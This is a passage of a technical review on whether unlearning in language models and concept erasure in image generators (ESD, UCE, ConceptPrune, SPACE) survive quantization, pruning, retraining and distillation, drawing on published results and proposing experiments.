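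These figures measure removal and retained ability, but they don't show whether the edits survive rounding. Concentrating the edits in a few blocks could help them survive. But rounding changes each weight separately, so a rounded update would no longer satisfy the condition exactly. Quantization could therefore weaken KUDA's protection of retained knowledge even where the removal survives.

### Repairs that anticipate rounding

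QUAIL, the method of Mishra and Mehreen, adds a penalty for staying too close to the original model's outputs. The penalty applies to the logits, the raw scores from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next word. For a forget example with logits $z$ in the original model and $z'$ in the new one, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\!\big(0,\; \tfrac{\Delta_q}{2} - |z'_k - z_k|\big)$$

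where $K$ is the number of logits and $\Delta_q$ is a margin, which they set to 1. The penalty disappears once every logit differs from the original by at least 0.5. Despite the name "quantization-aware unlearning", the training never rounds any weights. Mishra and Mehreen argue that a large difference in logits requires weight changes large enough to cross a bin boundary. This does not follow, because many tiny changes can add up to a large difference in the output. Ordinary unlearning works in just this way.

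In their results, the penalty had almost no benefit at 4 bits. Verbatim recall of the news articles was 24.4 without the penalty and 24.2 with it at the best setting. Several other settings gave more than 30, compared with 36.2 for the quantized original. They single out one setting because its measure of privacy leakage was close to the ideal value of zero at full precision, but at 4 bits it leaked as much as the original model.

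Khan and Sohel do include rounding in the training. Their objective asks the model to forget both at full precision and after simulated 4-bit rounding $Q$:

$$-\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f\big(Q(\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets. Rounding is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, rounds the weights when computing the loss but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient.

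The forgetting then survived 4-bit rounding, with accuracy on the forgotten questions at 4.0 percent at full precision and 4.4 percent after rounding. It stayed equally low when Khan and Sohel merged the adapters and quantized the whole model. But accuracy on the retained questions fell to 4.5 percent, from 52.1 percent with plain gradient ascent. A weaker setting, with $\alpha$ = 1, kept accuracy on the retained questions at 31.7 percent but left accuracy on the forgotten questions at 27.5 percent before quantization. Khan and Sohel present the method as proof that durable forgetting is possible, not as something ready to deploy.

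SalUn, an existing method that edits the weights that matter most to the forgetting loss, came close to the same durability with far less damage to retained knowledge. At a learning rate of 0.00005 for 300 steps, its average accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 0.9 percent at full precision to 10.0 percent after 4-bit rounding (5.1 to 14.7 percent across individual runs). At SalUn's published settings, which double the learning rate and extend training to 500 steps, accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 5.2 percent, and the model still answered 58 percent of the retained questions correctly. The published settings removed slightly less knowledge at full precision, but more of their effect survived rounding, as one would expect if larger edits survive better.

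## Concept erasure in quantized image models

The only direct test of concept erasure in image models at reduced precision goes no lower than 16 bits, the precision at which developers usually publish these models. Results from related models, and predictions based on how each erasure method changes the weights, suggest that most erasures should survive at 8 bits. At 4 bits, survival should depend on the method and on which layers the quantizer rounds.

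### A test at 16 bits

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) describes erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a method called TRuST. TRuST finds the cross-attention weights that most affect how well a picture matches the concept's name, updates only those weights, and repeats the search after every training step. Of its two variants, CIP penalizes the number of influential weights and CSR penalizes the model's sensitivity to them.

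The erased models ran in 32-bit floating point and in two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. The prompts came from I2P, a benchmark of inappropriate requests, and from UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the erased model's gradients to search for prompts that bring the concept back. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in the images.

| Variant | Precision | I2P prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk |
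|---|---|---|---|
| CIP | 32-bit | 0.83% | 4.9% |
| CIP | FP16 | 0.84% | 3.9% |
| CIP | BF16 | 0.87% | 4.4% |
| CSR | 32-bit | 0.98% | 5.3% |
| CSR | FP16 | 0.97% | 4.9% |
| CSR | BF16 | 0.96% | 5.2% |

The unprotected model's rates were 17.9 percent on I2P and 79.7 percent under UnlearnDiffAtk, so the erasure remained almost fully effective at 16 bits. The small differences between precisions may well be chance. All the UnlearnDiffAtk rates are consistent with 1,180 images per model, which would make the gap between 4.9 and 3.9 percent only 12 images. In the paper's main comparison, CIP scored 0.11 percent on I2P and 1.2 percent under UnlearnDiffAtk, far below the table's 32-bit figures, but this larger discrepancy is unrelated to precision.

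The test provides little evidence about cheap hardware, because 16-bit formats round weights so finely. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.000015 apart in FP16 and 0.00012 apart in BF16. With the step sizes from the earlier rounding example, the gap is 0.00055 at 8 bits and 0.01 at 4 bits. The 4-bit gap is about 80 times as wide as the BF16 gap.

TRuST is also unusually robust. In the main comparison, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 76.1 percent of the time against ESD and 43.0 percent against UCE. When Mansi and colleagues fine-tuned a TRuST model on 349 nude images for 30 steps, its I2P rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.38 percent. Because TRuST withstands deliberate retraining, it may also withstand rounding better than the older methods do.

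### The nearest evidence at 8 and 4 bits

Four searches of a large preprint archive on 6 December 2026 found no test of a concept-erased image generator quantized to 8 bits or below. They found none using INT8, INT4, NF4, FP8, GGUF files or SVDQuant, a method that moves extreme values into a separate low-rank branch. The searches did not cover the wider web, so they may have missed one.

The closest results come from models that interpret pictures. *SPACE* (2026) presents a method for erasing concepts from LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes images as input and answers in text. Quantization weakened the erasure but left most of it intact. On a collection of fruit and vegetable pictures, accuracy on the erased items was 5.4 percent at 16 bits and 10.6 percent at 4 bits. Accuracy on the retained items fell from 62.1 to 60.2 percent, so the increase on erased items did not come from a general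 improvement in recognizing produce.

In *RAZOR*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) used five methods to make CLIP forget particular people and objects, then quantized it. This is relevant to image models because early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, which RAZOR edits to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion. On one dataset, after a method that edits weights throughout the model, accuracy on the forgotten material was 42.0 percent at full precision, 58.4 percent at 8 bits and 54.4 percent at 4 bits. After RAZOR, which edits selected layers, it was 40.0 percent at full precision and 40.4 percent at both lower precisions.

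For four of the five methods, accuracy on retained material at 8 bits is 0.990 times its full-precision value on all three datasets. Separate measurements would normally vary more than that. The table would otherwise be good evidence for concentrated edits, but it deserves little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

### What quantization researchers measure

The gap exists partly because erasure researchers rarely test what happens when someone later changes the model. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) makes this criticism about fine-tuning, and it applies equally to compression. Quantization researchers do study such changes, but they mostly check whether the images still look good and match the prompt.

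An erased concept could return in full without affecting the scores reported in several recent papers, because the test prompts do not include it. *DMQ* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2025) reports FID and a variant of it. *PermuQuant* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a score that predicts human preferences and GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear. *HierarchicalPrune* (2025) reports that 4-bit weights lower GenEval and another preference score by 2.4 to 3.5 percent. *Post-Training Quantization via Residual Truncation and Zero Suppression for Diffusion Models* (2025) tests four 4-bit models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-schnell, on standard caption collections.

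In *Chameleon*, Sanyal and Chinchali (2026) present a method that chooses a number format for each part of an image model. They tested it on three models at 8 and 4 bits with 24,576 everyday captions, but they say in their ethics statement that they did not check whether it changes a model's behaviour on safety-relevant prompts. They warn users not to assume that safety results for the full-precision model still hold after quantization.

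Sanyal and Chinchali's results also show why good image scores cannot replace a safety test. For SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, FID improved from 16.16 at 16 bits to 14.43 with 4-bit weights, and they have no confirmed explanation. Quantization evidently changed what the model draws, but FID does not measure whether the quantized model still behaves like the original.

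### Predictions about the edit itself

Everything from here to the end of the section is prediction. The calculations are rough and do not come from the literature.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning changes each weight in a language model by only 1/828 to 1/47 of the distance between neighbouring NF4 values. Even so, accuracy on the removed material rose by at most 5 percentage points after quantization, which fits the earlier argument that many tiny edits can survive together.

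ESD's edits are probably larger relative to the quantization step size. A weight moves by about 0.0003 in total if ESD's training updates go back and forth at random, and by about 0.01 if they all go the same way. With the step sizes above, that is 3 to 100 percent of a step at 4 bits, and 0.5 to 18 steps at 8 bits. ESD should therefore survive 8-bit rounding almost unchanged and keep more of its effect at 4 bits than most language-model unlearning does.

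To check this, a researcher could count how many edited weights still differ from the original's after rounding, as Ranjan and colleagues do in their work on layer selection. The researcher should report this count with the unsafe-generation rate, the share of images that a detector flags as unsafe, for the original and erased models at each precision. The quantized model must also still be able to draw people, because a badly damaged model produces little nudity either way. Abitante and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where gradient ascent without a retain term seemed to survive quantization only because the model had lost nearly all its other abilities.

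**ESD's safety margin.** In the earlier numerical example, ESD lowers the prompted prediction from 0.5 to −0.1, below the unprompted prediction of 0.2. Undoing half of that edit would bring the prompted prediction back to 0.2, leaving no difference for guidance to amplify, so rounding would have to undo more than half before the prompt pulled the picture towards the concept again.

UCE has no such margin when it replaces a concept with the empty prompt. Undoing a tenth of the edit restores about a tenth of the concept's influence, which guidance then amplifies. A partial loss of the edit should therefore matter less for ESD than for UCE. Researchers could test this without quantization by blending the weights from before and after erasure in different proportions and recording when the concept returns.

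**Size of UCE's edit.** UCE may not need a margin, because its edit is large where it matters. For a single erased concept with embedding $c$, the formula for the new weights simplifies to

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = \big(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c\big)\,c^\top\big(cc^\top + YY^\top\big)^{-1}$$

where $v^*$ is again the substitute output and $Y$ holds the preserved concepts. The edit therefore has to shift the layer's output for the erased word all the way to the substitute, however little each weight changes.

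Suppose this shift is about as large as the output itself, and the preserved concepts hardly constrain the edit. Early Stable Diffusion models use embeddings of 768 numbers. If the weights and inputs look roughly random, spreading the shift over 768 inputs changes each weight by about 1/28 of its typical size. For a typical weight of 0.025, the change is 0.0009, or 9 percent of a 4-bit step. By the formula in the previous section, the edit's effect on the output is then nearly 9 times the rounding noise. If the old output and the substitute are much more alike, the effect is far smaller relative to the noise.

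UCE should survive 4-bit rounding as long as the quantized model still follows ordinary prompts and the substitute is clearly different from the erased concept. One can test this with little compute and no images by passing the erased word's embedding through the quantized key and value matrices and checking whether the result is closer to the substitute's output or to the erased word's original output.

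Quantizers often leave sensitive layers at higher precision, so whether an edit gets rounded depends on where it is. On SDXL, Sanyal and Chinchali keep the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers at 16 bits, along with both text encoders. Their method would leave the key and value matrices that UCE edits untouched but round many of the weights that ESD-u changes.

Two 4-bit versions of the same concept-erased model may therefore differ in safety even if their images look equally good. A researcher could test this by quantizing only the edited layers in one copy and only the other layers in another, then comparing how often each generates unsafe images.

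### Predictions about the rest of the system

An erasure adapter kept separate from a quantized model's weights still adds its full correction, although those weights differ slightly from the ones it was trained on. Separate adapters will therefore probably preserve erasure better at 4 bits than adapters merged into the weights before quantization, whose corrections are rounded along with the weights.

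The language-model evidence for this is mixed. Khan and Sohel saw forgotten answers return when they rounded the adapters alone, but not when they merged the adapters into the model and converted it all to NF4. This could be tested in an image model by using one adapter both ways with the same quantized base and comparing the results on the same prompts and starting noise.

**Text encoder.** Rounding the text encoder moves the erased word's embedding from $c$ to a nearby point $c + \delta$. In the simple case above, where preserved concepts hardly constrain the edit, UCE's correction changes by a factor of

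$$1 + \frac{c \cdot \delta}{\lVert c \rVert^2}$$

A 5 percent shift in the embedding can change the correction by at most 5 percent. Textual inversion gets around erasure because it can search far from the original word's embedding. Rounding error stays close to that embedding and isn't directed at recovering the erased concept, so quantizing only the text encoder should do little harm to an erasure in the denoiser.

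There are two exceptions. If the developer preserves concepts very similar to the erased one, the edit depends on small differences between their embeddings, so a small shift matters more. If the erasure is in the text encoder, as with RAZOR, quantizing the encoder rounds the edited weights directly. Quantizing the encoder and the denoiser separately would show which one causes any change.

**Calibration prompts.** Many quantizers use sample prompts to decide how to round. Sanyal and Chinchali use 128 captions of everyday photographs, but on SDXL these affect only the rounding of activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers. In Cheng and colleagues' PermuQuant, the samples also affect how the weights are grouped, because the method reorders a layer's channels only if this reduces the error on calibration data.

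If the calibration samples never mention the erased concept, the quantizer is not optimized to preserve the model's response to it. Calibration on ordinary captions should therefore protect erasure no better than plain rounding, just as GPTQ and AWQ failed to protect unlearning in language models. Adding prompts for the erased concept should help, provided the quantizer is set to match the erased model's outputs and not the original's. Quantizing the same erased model once with ordinary captions alone and once with the added prompts would test this directly.

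In the DMQ paper, Lee and colleagues studied how errors build up during denoising by adding a little random noise to a quantized model's activations at one step at a time. Quantization error was largest in the late steps, but noise added in the early steps also substantially damaged the final image because later steps built on it.

Quantization errors in the early steps could produce a partly formed picture in which the erased concept is already taking shape. But the edit acts at every step, so later steps may steer the picture away from the concept again. Because the early steps largely settle the composition, errors there probably account for most of any loss of erasure at 4 bits. They probably also weaken the erasure of nudity more than that of an artist's style, which depends more on fine texture. Few-step models are more sensitive to rounding and would also have fewer chances to correct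 an early error.

An experiment could run the quantized denoiser for the early steps and the full-precision one for the rest, then swap them, starting from the same noise each time. If the erased concept returns mainly when the early steps are quantized, a developer could protect the erasure by running only those steps at higher precision, but would have to keep two copies of the denoiser.

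## Pruning and concept erasure

A heavily pruned image model usually needs more training before it can generate good images again. For a model with an erased concept, this retraining is probably a greater risk than the loss of weights, since even a short round of training on unrelated images can bring the concept back. A developer can also use pruning to erase a concept, by finding the weights it depends on and setting them to zero.

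### Why pruned models need retraining

Removing weights does not by itself lead back to an erased concept. The following argument does not come from the literature. After a UCE edit, the erased word produces the substitute output $v^*$. If pruning then removes a random fraction $f$ of the edited matrix's weights, the average output for that word is

$$(1-f)\,v^*$$

The output after pruning is a weaker version of the substitute, plus some noise, and contains nothing of the old output. Rounding, by contrast, can cancel individual edits. ESD's edits are harder to analyse because they affect many layers, but every weight left in place by unstructured pruning at least keeps its full edit.

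The trouble starts with the repair. Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models*, retrain a pruned model by minimizing a sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \lambda_{\text{feat}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

The loss used to retrain the pruned model has three terms. The first is the ordinary denoising loss on captioned pictures. The second compares the pruned model's noise predictions with the original model's, and the third compares the two models' intermediate results block by block. The last two terms are a form of distillation, with the original model as the teacher. They made the pruned model recover faster at both sizes tested, which needed 55 and 80 percent of the original's computation.

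For their main experiments, Shirkavand and colleagues pruned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 80 percent of its computation and retrained it for 20,000 steps on MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. The retrained model could still generate images in the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, although the retraining data did not include those styles.

Filtering the retraining data doesn't remove either likely source of this ability. One is the surviving weights, which hold much of the original's knowledge: a pruned network recovered far faster than a randomly initialized network of the same shape. The other is the teacher, whose behaviour the pruned model learns to copy. By contrast, the pruned and retrained model produced less nudity than the original even before any erasure, so retraining on everyday photographs may weaken some concepts. The original model in this experiment had no erased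 concepts, so the result shows that unwanted concepts survive pruning but doesn't show whether erased ones return.

### Suppressing a concept during retraining

The obvious procedure has two stages: retrain the pruned model until it draws well, then erase the concept. But erasure moves the weights away from the values that restored quality, and more training to repair the damage could weaken the erasure. Shirkavand and colleagues therefore combine the two stages in a bilevel problem, in which one optimization sits inside another:

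$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c) \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta \in \arg\min \mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the pruned model's weights, $\theta^*$ for the original's, $c$ for the unwanted concept and $c'$ for a harmless substitute. The condition on the right, the lower level, requires the pruned model to be as good as retraining can make it. The upper level selects from these models the one that responds to the unwanted prompt as the original responds to the harmless one.

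Solving this exactly would take too much computation, so the method replaces the condition with a penalty. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}$ is the quantity that the upper level minimizes, the new objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\theta) - \min_{\vartheta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(\vartheta)\big]$$

The bracket measures how far the model falls short of the best possible retraining, and $\vartheta$ stands for weights that are only retrained. In practice, training alternates 20 retraining steps with one suppression step. About 950 of the 20,000 steps suppress the concept, using the same kind of update as ESD.

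The benefit may come mainly from restoring quality and suppressing the concept at the same time, and less from the nested formulation. The term with $\vartheta$ does not change when $\theta$ changes, so it contributes nothing to the gradient for $\theta$. If the two sets of weights were separate, the method would amount to training on a weighted sum of the two losses. The two sets can influence each other only if they overlap, which the paper allows.

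Shirkavand and colleagues compared this method with two-stage versions that used ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune, which sets selected weights to zero. They tried to remove all three painters' styles, with 50 prompts for each. The style score measures similarity to the pictures made by the model retrained without erasure, so that model scores 100 by definition. FID is computed on images generated from ordinary captions.

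| Pruned model | Style similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, no erasure | 100 | 22.2 |
| Retrained, then ESD | 61.5 | 30.4 |
| Retrained, then UCE | 65.1 | 26.6 |
| Retrained, then ConceptPrune | 53.2 | 27.9 |
| Bilevel method | 39.0 | 22.2 |

The bilevel method removed more of the styles than any two-stage version, with almost no loss of quality. The two-stage models had even trained slightly longer, because their erasure followed a full 20,000 steps of retraining.

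### Pruning a model after erasure

In an appendix, Shirkavand and colleagues also erased nudity from the full model with ESD, then pruned and retrained it. This is the order that matters most for published models. The table shows how often adversarial prompts still produced nudity. AdvUnlearn is an erasure method that trains the model against such prompts.

| Procedure | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
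| Prune, retrain, then ESD | 62.7% | 32.5 |
| ESD, then prune and retrain | 59.8% | 39.1 |
| Prune, retrain, then ConceptPrune | 54.9% | 29.6 |
| Prune, retrain, then AdvUnlearn | 36.6% | 36.2 |
| Bilevel method with ESD | 57.0% | 26.8 |
| Bilevel method with AdvUnlearn | 32.4% | 26.9 |

Erasing first left the model about as resistant to attack as erasing last. If the test used 142 prompts, as the percentages suggest, the gap between the first two rows is only about four images. Erasing first reduced quality more, probably because the pruned model learned from a teacher already degraded by erasure. The erasure method affected resistance much more than the order did. Attack success was about 25 points lower with AdvUnlearn than with ESD, in both the two-stage and bilevel methods.

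The experiment does not show how far pruning and retraining undid the erasure, because there is no attack rate for the erased model before pruning. It also used the erased model as the teacher, so the pruned model had no example of the unwanted concept to copy. Pruning an erased model and then retraining it to imitate the original, unprotected version would be riskier, because distillation would train the pruned model to behave like one that still has the concept. Shirkavand and colleagues did not test this.

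### How much training alone can restore

Researchers have tested the effect of later training more thoroughly on unpruned models. *Erased but Recoverable* describes erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then teaching the model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. The training took 200 steps and used DreamBooth, LoRA adapters or Custom Diffusion, which are common methods for customizing image models. The table shows how often a detector found nudity in images the model then generated from ordinary prompts.

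| Erasure method | Before training | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

UCE's rate roughly doubled with all three kinds of training, even though the training photographs were unrelated to nudity. Co-Erasing, which learns from images as well as text, had one of the two best results before training but lost much of its effect afterward. A low rate at release therefore does not guarantee that the erasure will last.

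The rates exaggerate the amount of explicit content because the detector also counts bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures. There is also no comparison with the original model before and after the same training, so part of each rise could be a general change in what the model draws. Some of the rise does look like a return towards the original model. After DreamBooth training, the pictures matched ordinary captions better than before for every method except SHACE, so training seems to have undone some of the side effects of erasure along with the erasure itself. The same thing happened when language models reverted at 4 bits.

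Durability also depends on the erased concept, so a developer can't test one concept and assume that others will behave alike. For guns, DreamBooth training raised ESD's rate from 2 to 24 percent but UCE's only from 8 to 10 percent. For Van Gogh's style, ESD's rate rose from 2 to 8 percent and UCE's stayed at 2 percent.

The two methods that held up best account for later training. ResAlign simulates it while erasing the concept. SHACE, introduced in *Erased but Recoverable*, first finds the attention heads that change least when people customize a model. It freezes 30 of these heads during erasure, so the edit goes into the others. The idea is that later training tends to keep and reuse the stable heads, which makes them a poor place for the edit.

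A control experiment on guns supports freezing heads more than it supports this explanation. After DreamBooth training, the rate rose from 0 to 34 percent with no frozen heads and from 0 to 6 percent with the 30 most stable heads frozen. But freezing 30 random heads worked just as well (from 2 to 4 percent), as did freezing the 30 least stable ones (from 0 to 4 percent). Choosing the stable heads helped mainly against adversarial prompts, which succeeded 16 percent of the time after training, compared with 42 percent for random heads and 38 percent for the least stable ones. Most of that advantage existed before training.

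Retraining a pruned model can involve much more training than the dog experiment did. Shirkavand and colleagues used 100 times as many steps, each with 64 pictures. But their data covered a wide range of everyday scenes and a teacher model guided the pruned model throughout, so we can't use the dog experiment to predict how much of an erased concept would return. The experiment does show that a few minutes of harmless training can weaken an erasure.

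### ConceptPrune: erasing by removing weights

Pruning can compress a model by removing its least important weights, or erase a concept by removing the weights most important to that concept. One reason to erase by pruning is that, according to *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024), ordinary erasure only deactivates a concept's internal signals, and attacks can reactivate them.

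Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), in *ConceptPrune*, look for these weights in the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In each layer, a first matrix produces the activations of a set of neurons and a second matrix $W$ combines them into the output. ConceptPrune runs the model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". It then scores every weight in the second matrix with Wanda, a pruning rule for language models, where researchers have also used such rules to locate the weights behind refusal:

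$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert_2$$

Here $h_j$ contains the activations of neuron $j$ across all prompts and image positions. A weight scores high if it is large and its neuron is active.

ConceptPrune zeroes a weight if its score is among the top few percent in its row when the prompts include the concept, and is higher with the concept than without it. Since $W_{ij}$ is the same in both cases, the second condition depends only on whether the neuron is more active when the concept is present. The method repeats the search at each of the early denoising steps, typically the first 10 of 50, and zeroes every weight it selects at any of them.

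This kind of erasure takes no training and sets only about 0.12 percent of the model's weights to zero, too few to make it noticeably smaller. In the uniform quantization described earlier, zero always rounds to zero, so the erasure should survive rounding better than many small edits would. Retraining is a greater risk, because it can give the zeroed weights new values unless the software holds them at zero. Both points are predictions.

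The loss in image quality varies widely between models. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ConceptPrune with ESD and UCE on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The table gives the average share of images in which a classifier no longer found the concept. FID here appears to measure distance from the unedited model's images.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4, forgotten | Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID | SDXL, forgotten | SDXL, FID |
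|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.3% | 87.0 | 41.6% | 81.0 |
| UCE | 66.2% | 65.1 | 45.0% | 96.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 51.3% | 81.1 | 77.9% | 197.3 |

On SDXL, ConceptPrune had the highest forgetting rate but changed the pictures far more than the other methods. For nudity, its forgetting rate was 100 percent and its FID was 259, which suggests that much of the apparent success came from damage to the model. Xiahou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and Chavhan and colleagues developed ConceptPrune on a smaller model, so better settings might reduce the damage. On Shirkavand and colleagues' pruned model, ConceptPrune removed more than ESD and harmed quality less.

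ConceptPrune's resistance to attack is more impressive. On SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk produced nudity 1.4 percent of the time after ConceptPrune, compared with 30.8 percent after ESD and 36.6 percent with no erasure. One weakness of the approach, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Roots Beneath the Cut*, is that the pattern of removed weights can reveal what the developer erased.

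### SPACE: erasing and shrinking together

ConceptPrune removes too few weights to save space. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, present a method that erases a concept and makes part of the model smaller in the same operation. They call it SPACE, but it is unrelated to the method of that name for LLaVA. It adds a penalty to a version of UCE's objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{UCE}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UCE}}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

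The penalty makes every nonzero weight costly, so the best solution has many zeros. Unlike UCE, this objective has no one-step solution. SPACE repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the UCE part, then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount $a$:

$$w \leftarrow \text{sign}(w)\cdot\max(|w| - a,\; 0)$$

If $a$ is 0.002, a weight of 0.025 becomes 0.023 and a weight of 0.0015 becomes zero. A thousand rounds take less than two minutes on one graphics card.

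Novello and Tonello designed SPACE because UCE works less well on larger models. They believe UCE spreads its edit too thinly across the key and value matrices in SDXL, which contain 340 million weights, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In their tests, SPACE without its sparsity penalty did not erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, so the sparsity seems to matter.

SPACE also removed more nudity than UCE. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity fell from 66.9 percent to 39.4 percent with UCE, 21.1 percent with SPACE and 2.8 percent with a stronger penalty. With one set of adversarial prompts, the share fell from 71.6 percent to 61.9, 14.1 and 6.3 percent, respectively. On SDXL, the number of images with nudity fell from 61 to 37 with UCE and to 16 with SPACE.

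Between 80 and 90 percent of the weights in SDXL's key and value matrices became zero. Erasing Van Gogh's style reduced the size of these matrices from 630 megabytes to 188. The rest of the model stayed the same size.

The main drawback is damage to similar concepts. After SPACE erased Van Gogh from SDXL, a classifier's recognition rate for his style fell from 100 to 72 percent. The rate for Picasso, whose style was supposed to stay, fell further, from 100 to 58 percent, and the rate for Warhol fell from 98 to 74 percent. UCE kept Picasso at 98 percent and Warhol at 96 percent but reduced Van Gogh only to 86 percent.

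A stronger penalty erases more nudity and saves more storage, but it also changes unrelated pictures more. On Juggernaut-XL, a model based on SDXL, raising $\lambda$ from 0.025 to 0.04 cut the number of images with nudity from 48 to 19 and the storage for the edited matrices from 149 to 71 megabytes. The KID, a measure of how much unrelated pictures have changed, rose from 0.004 to 0.011. Some of the extra erasure may therefore come from a general loss of response to prompts. Novello and Tonello did not test whether the erasure would survive retraining the sparse model to restore its quality.

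### Which order works best

For a developer who controls the whole process, the best-supported approach is to prune first and then suppress the concept during retraining. With the same erasure method, this joint training gave better image quality than pruning and erasing in separate stages, in either order, and was at least as resistant to attack. The evidence comes from one research group, one base model and one level of pruning, so it is a reason to try joint training first but doesn't prove that it always works better.

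If joint training is impractical, the developer should erase the concept last, so that no later training can undo the erasure. In the one direct comparison, erasing first was about equally resistant but produced worse images. ConceptPrune is well suited to this last step because it needs no training of its own.

A developer who publishes an erased model cannot choose the order of erasure and pruning, because other people will prune it. The developer can choose an erasure method that withstands later training, such as ResAlign or SHACE. Whoever prunes the model should use the erased version as the teacher during retraining, even if the original would restore image quality faster. Measuring the unsafe-generation rate after pruning and again after retraining would show which step weakened the erasure.

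## Distillation into faster image models

Few-step models provide the most direct evidence of how compression affects concept erasure. Ziv and Sharif measured how often two few-step models (the students) and the slower models they were distilled from (the teachers) generated nudity, before and after erasure. The students generated it more often than their teachers both times. Part of the gap after erasure comes from the students' higher starting rate, and how much less effective the erasure itself becomes varies widely between methods.

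### Unprotected students and their teachers

The first pair is Stability AI's SD3.5 Large and its student, SD3.5 Turbo. Turbo was made by adversarial distillation, which trains a student both to match its teacher and to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. For the second pair, Ziv and Sharif distilled FLUX.1 [dev] themselves. Their method, SCFM, trains the student to cover the distance of two smaller steps in one large step, and it trains only an adapter. They filtered likely pornography out of the training pictures. The teachers ran for 28 and 50 steps and the students for four.

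Each model generated five images for each of 1,000 sexually explicit prompts, and two detectors checked the images. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. SD-Checker, the filter supplied with early Stable Diffusion releases, compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of a fixed set of unsafe concepts. The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged and the share of prompts for which it flagged at least one of the five images.

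| Model | NudeNet, single image | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker, single image | SD-Checker, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (teacher) | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] (teacher undisclosed) | 23.5% | 51.9% | 56.2% | 80.2% |

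Both students did worse than their teachers on all four measures. NudeNet's single-image rate rose by 33 percent for SD3.5 and 28 percent for FLUX. The any-of-five rates rose by only 12 and 15 percent, perhaps because few-step models tend to produce similar images from different starting noise, so extra attempts add less.

FLUX.1 [schnell], Black Forest Labs' own few-step model, did slightly better than FLUX.1 [dev] on every measure. The company has not disclosed which model it distilled to make [schnell], so [dev] may not be its teacher.

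The FLUX SCFM result has a different weakness, because the student ran at a guidance scale of 5 and the teacher at 3.5, the usual setting for each. Stronger guidance makes pictures follow an explicit prompt more closely, so it could raise the rate even if distillation had no effect. Running the teacher at 5 as well would show how much of the gap remains. Guidance could also have affected Turbo's result, but this is harder to test because Turbo has guidance of undisclosed strength built into its weights.

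*T2ISafety* (2025), a benchmark with 1,787 prompts for toxic content, found that 17 percent of SDXL's images were unsafe, compared with 49 percent for SDXL-Turbo and 38 percent for SDXL-Lightning, both distilled versions of SDXL. But SDXL's rate was unusually low. The other undistilled diffusion models had rates of 36 to 50 percent, about the same as the two distilled models.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same SD3.5 pair on sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. On a set of 30 detailed prompts, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 28 percent of the teacher's images and 20 percent of the student's. A second classifier rated the student less safe on three of five prompt sets and safer on the other two.

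Leng and colleagues also found that these models often produced garbled images, which the moderation classifier nearly always marked as safe. On 50 crude forum posts used as prompts, 80 percent of the teacher's images and 66 percent of the student's were garbled. If the same pattern holds for their other prompts, garbling made the teacher look safer than it was, so it can't explain why the teacher sometimes scored worse than the student. The evidence that distillation makes models less safe is therefore much stronger for nudity in response to explicit prompts than for unsafe content in general.

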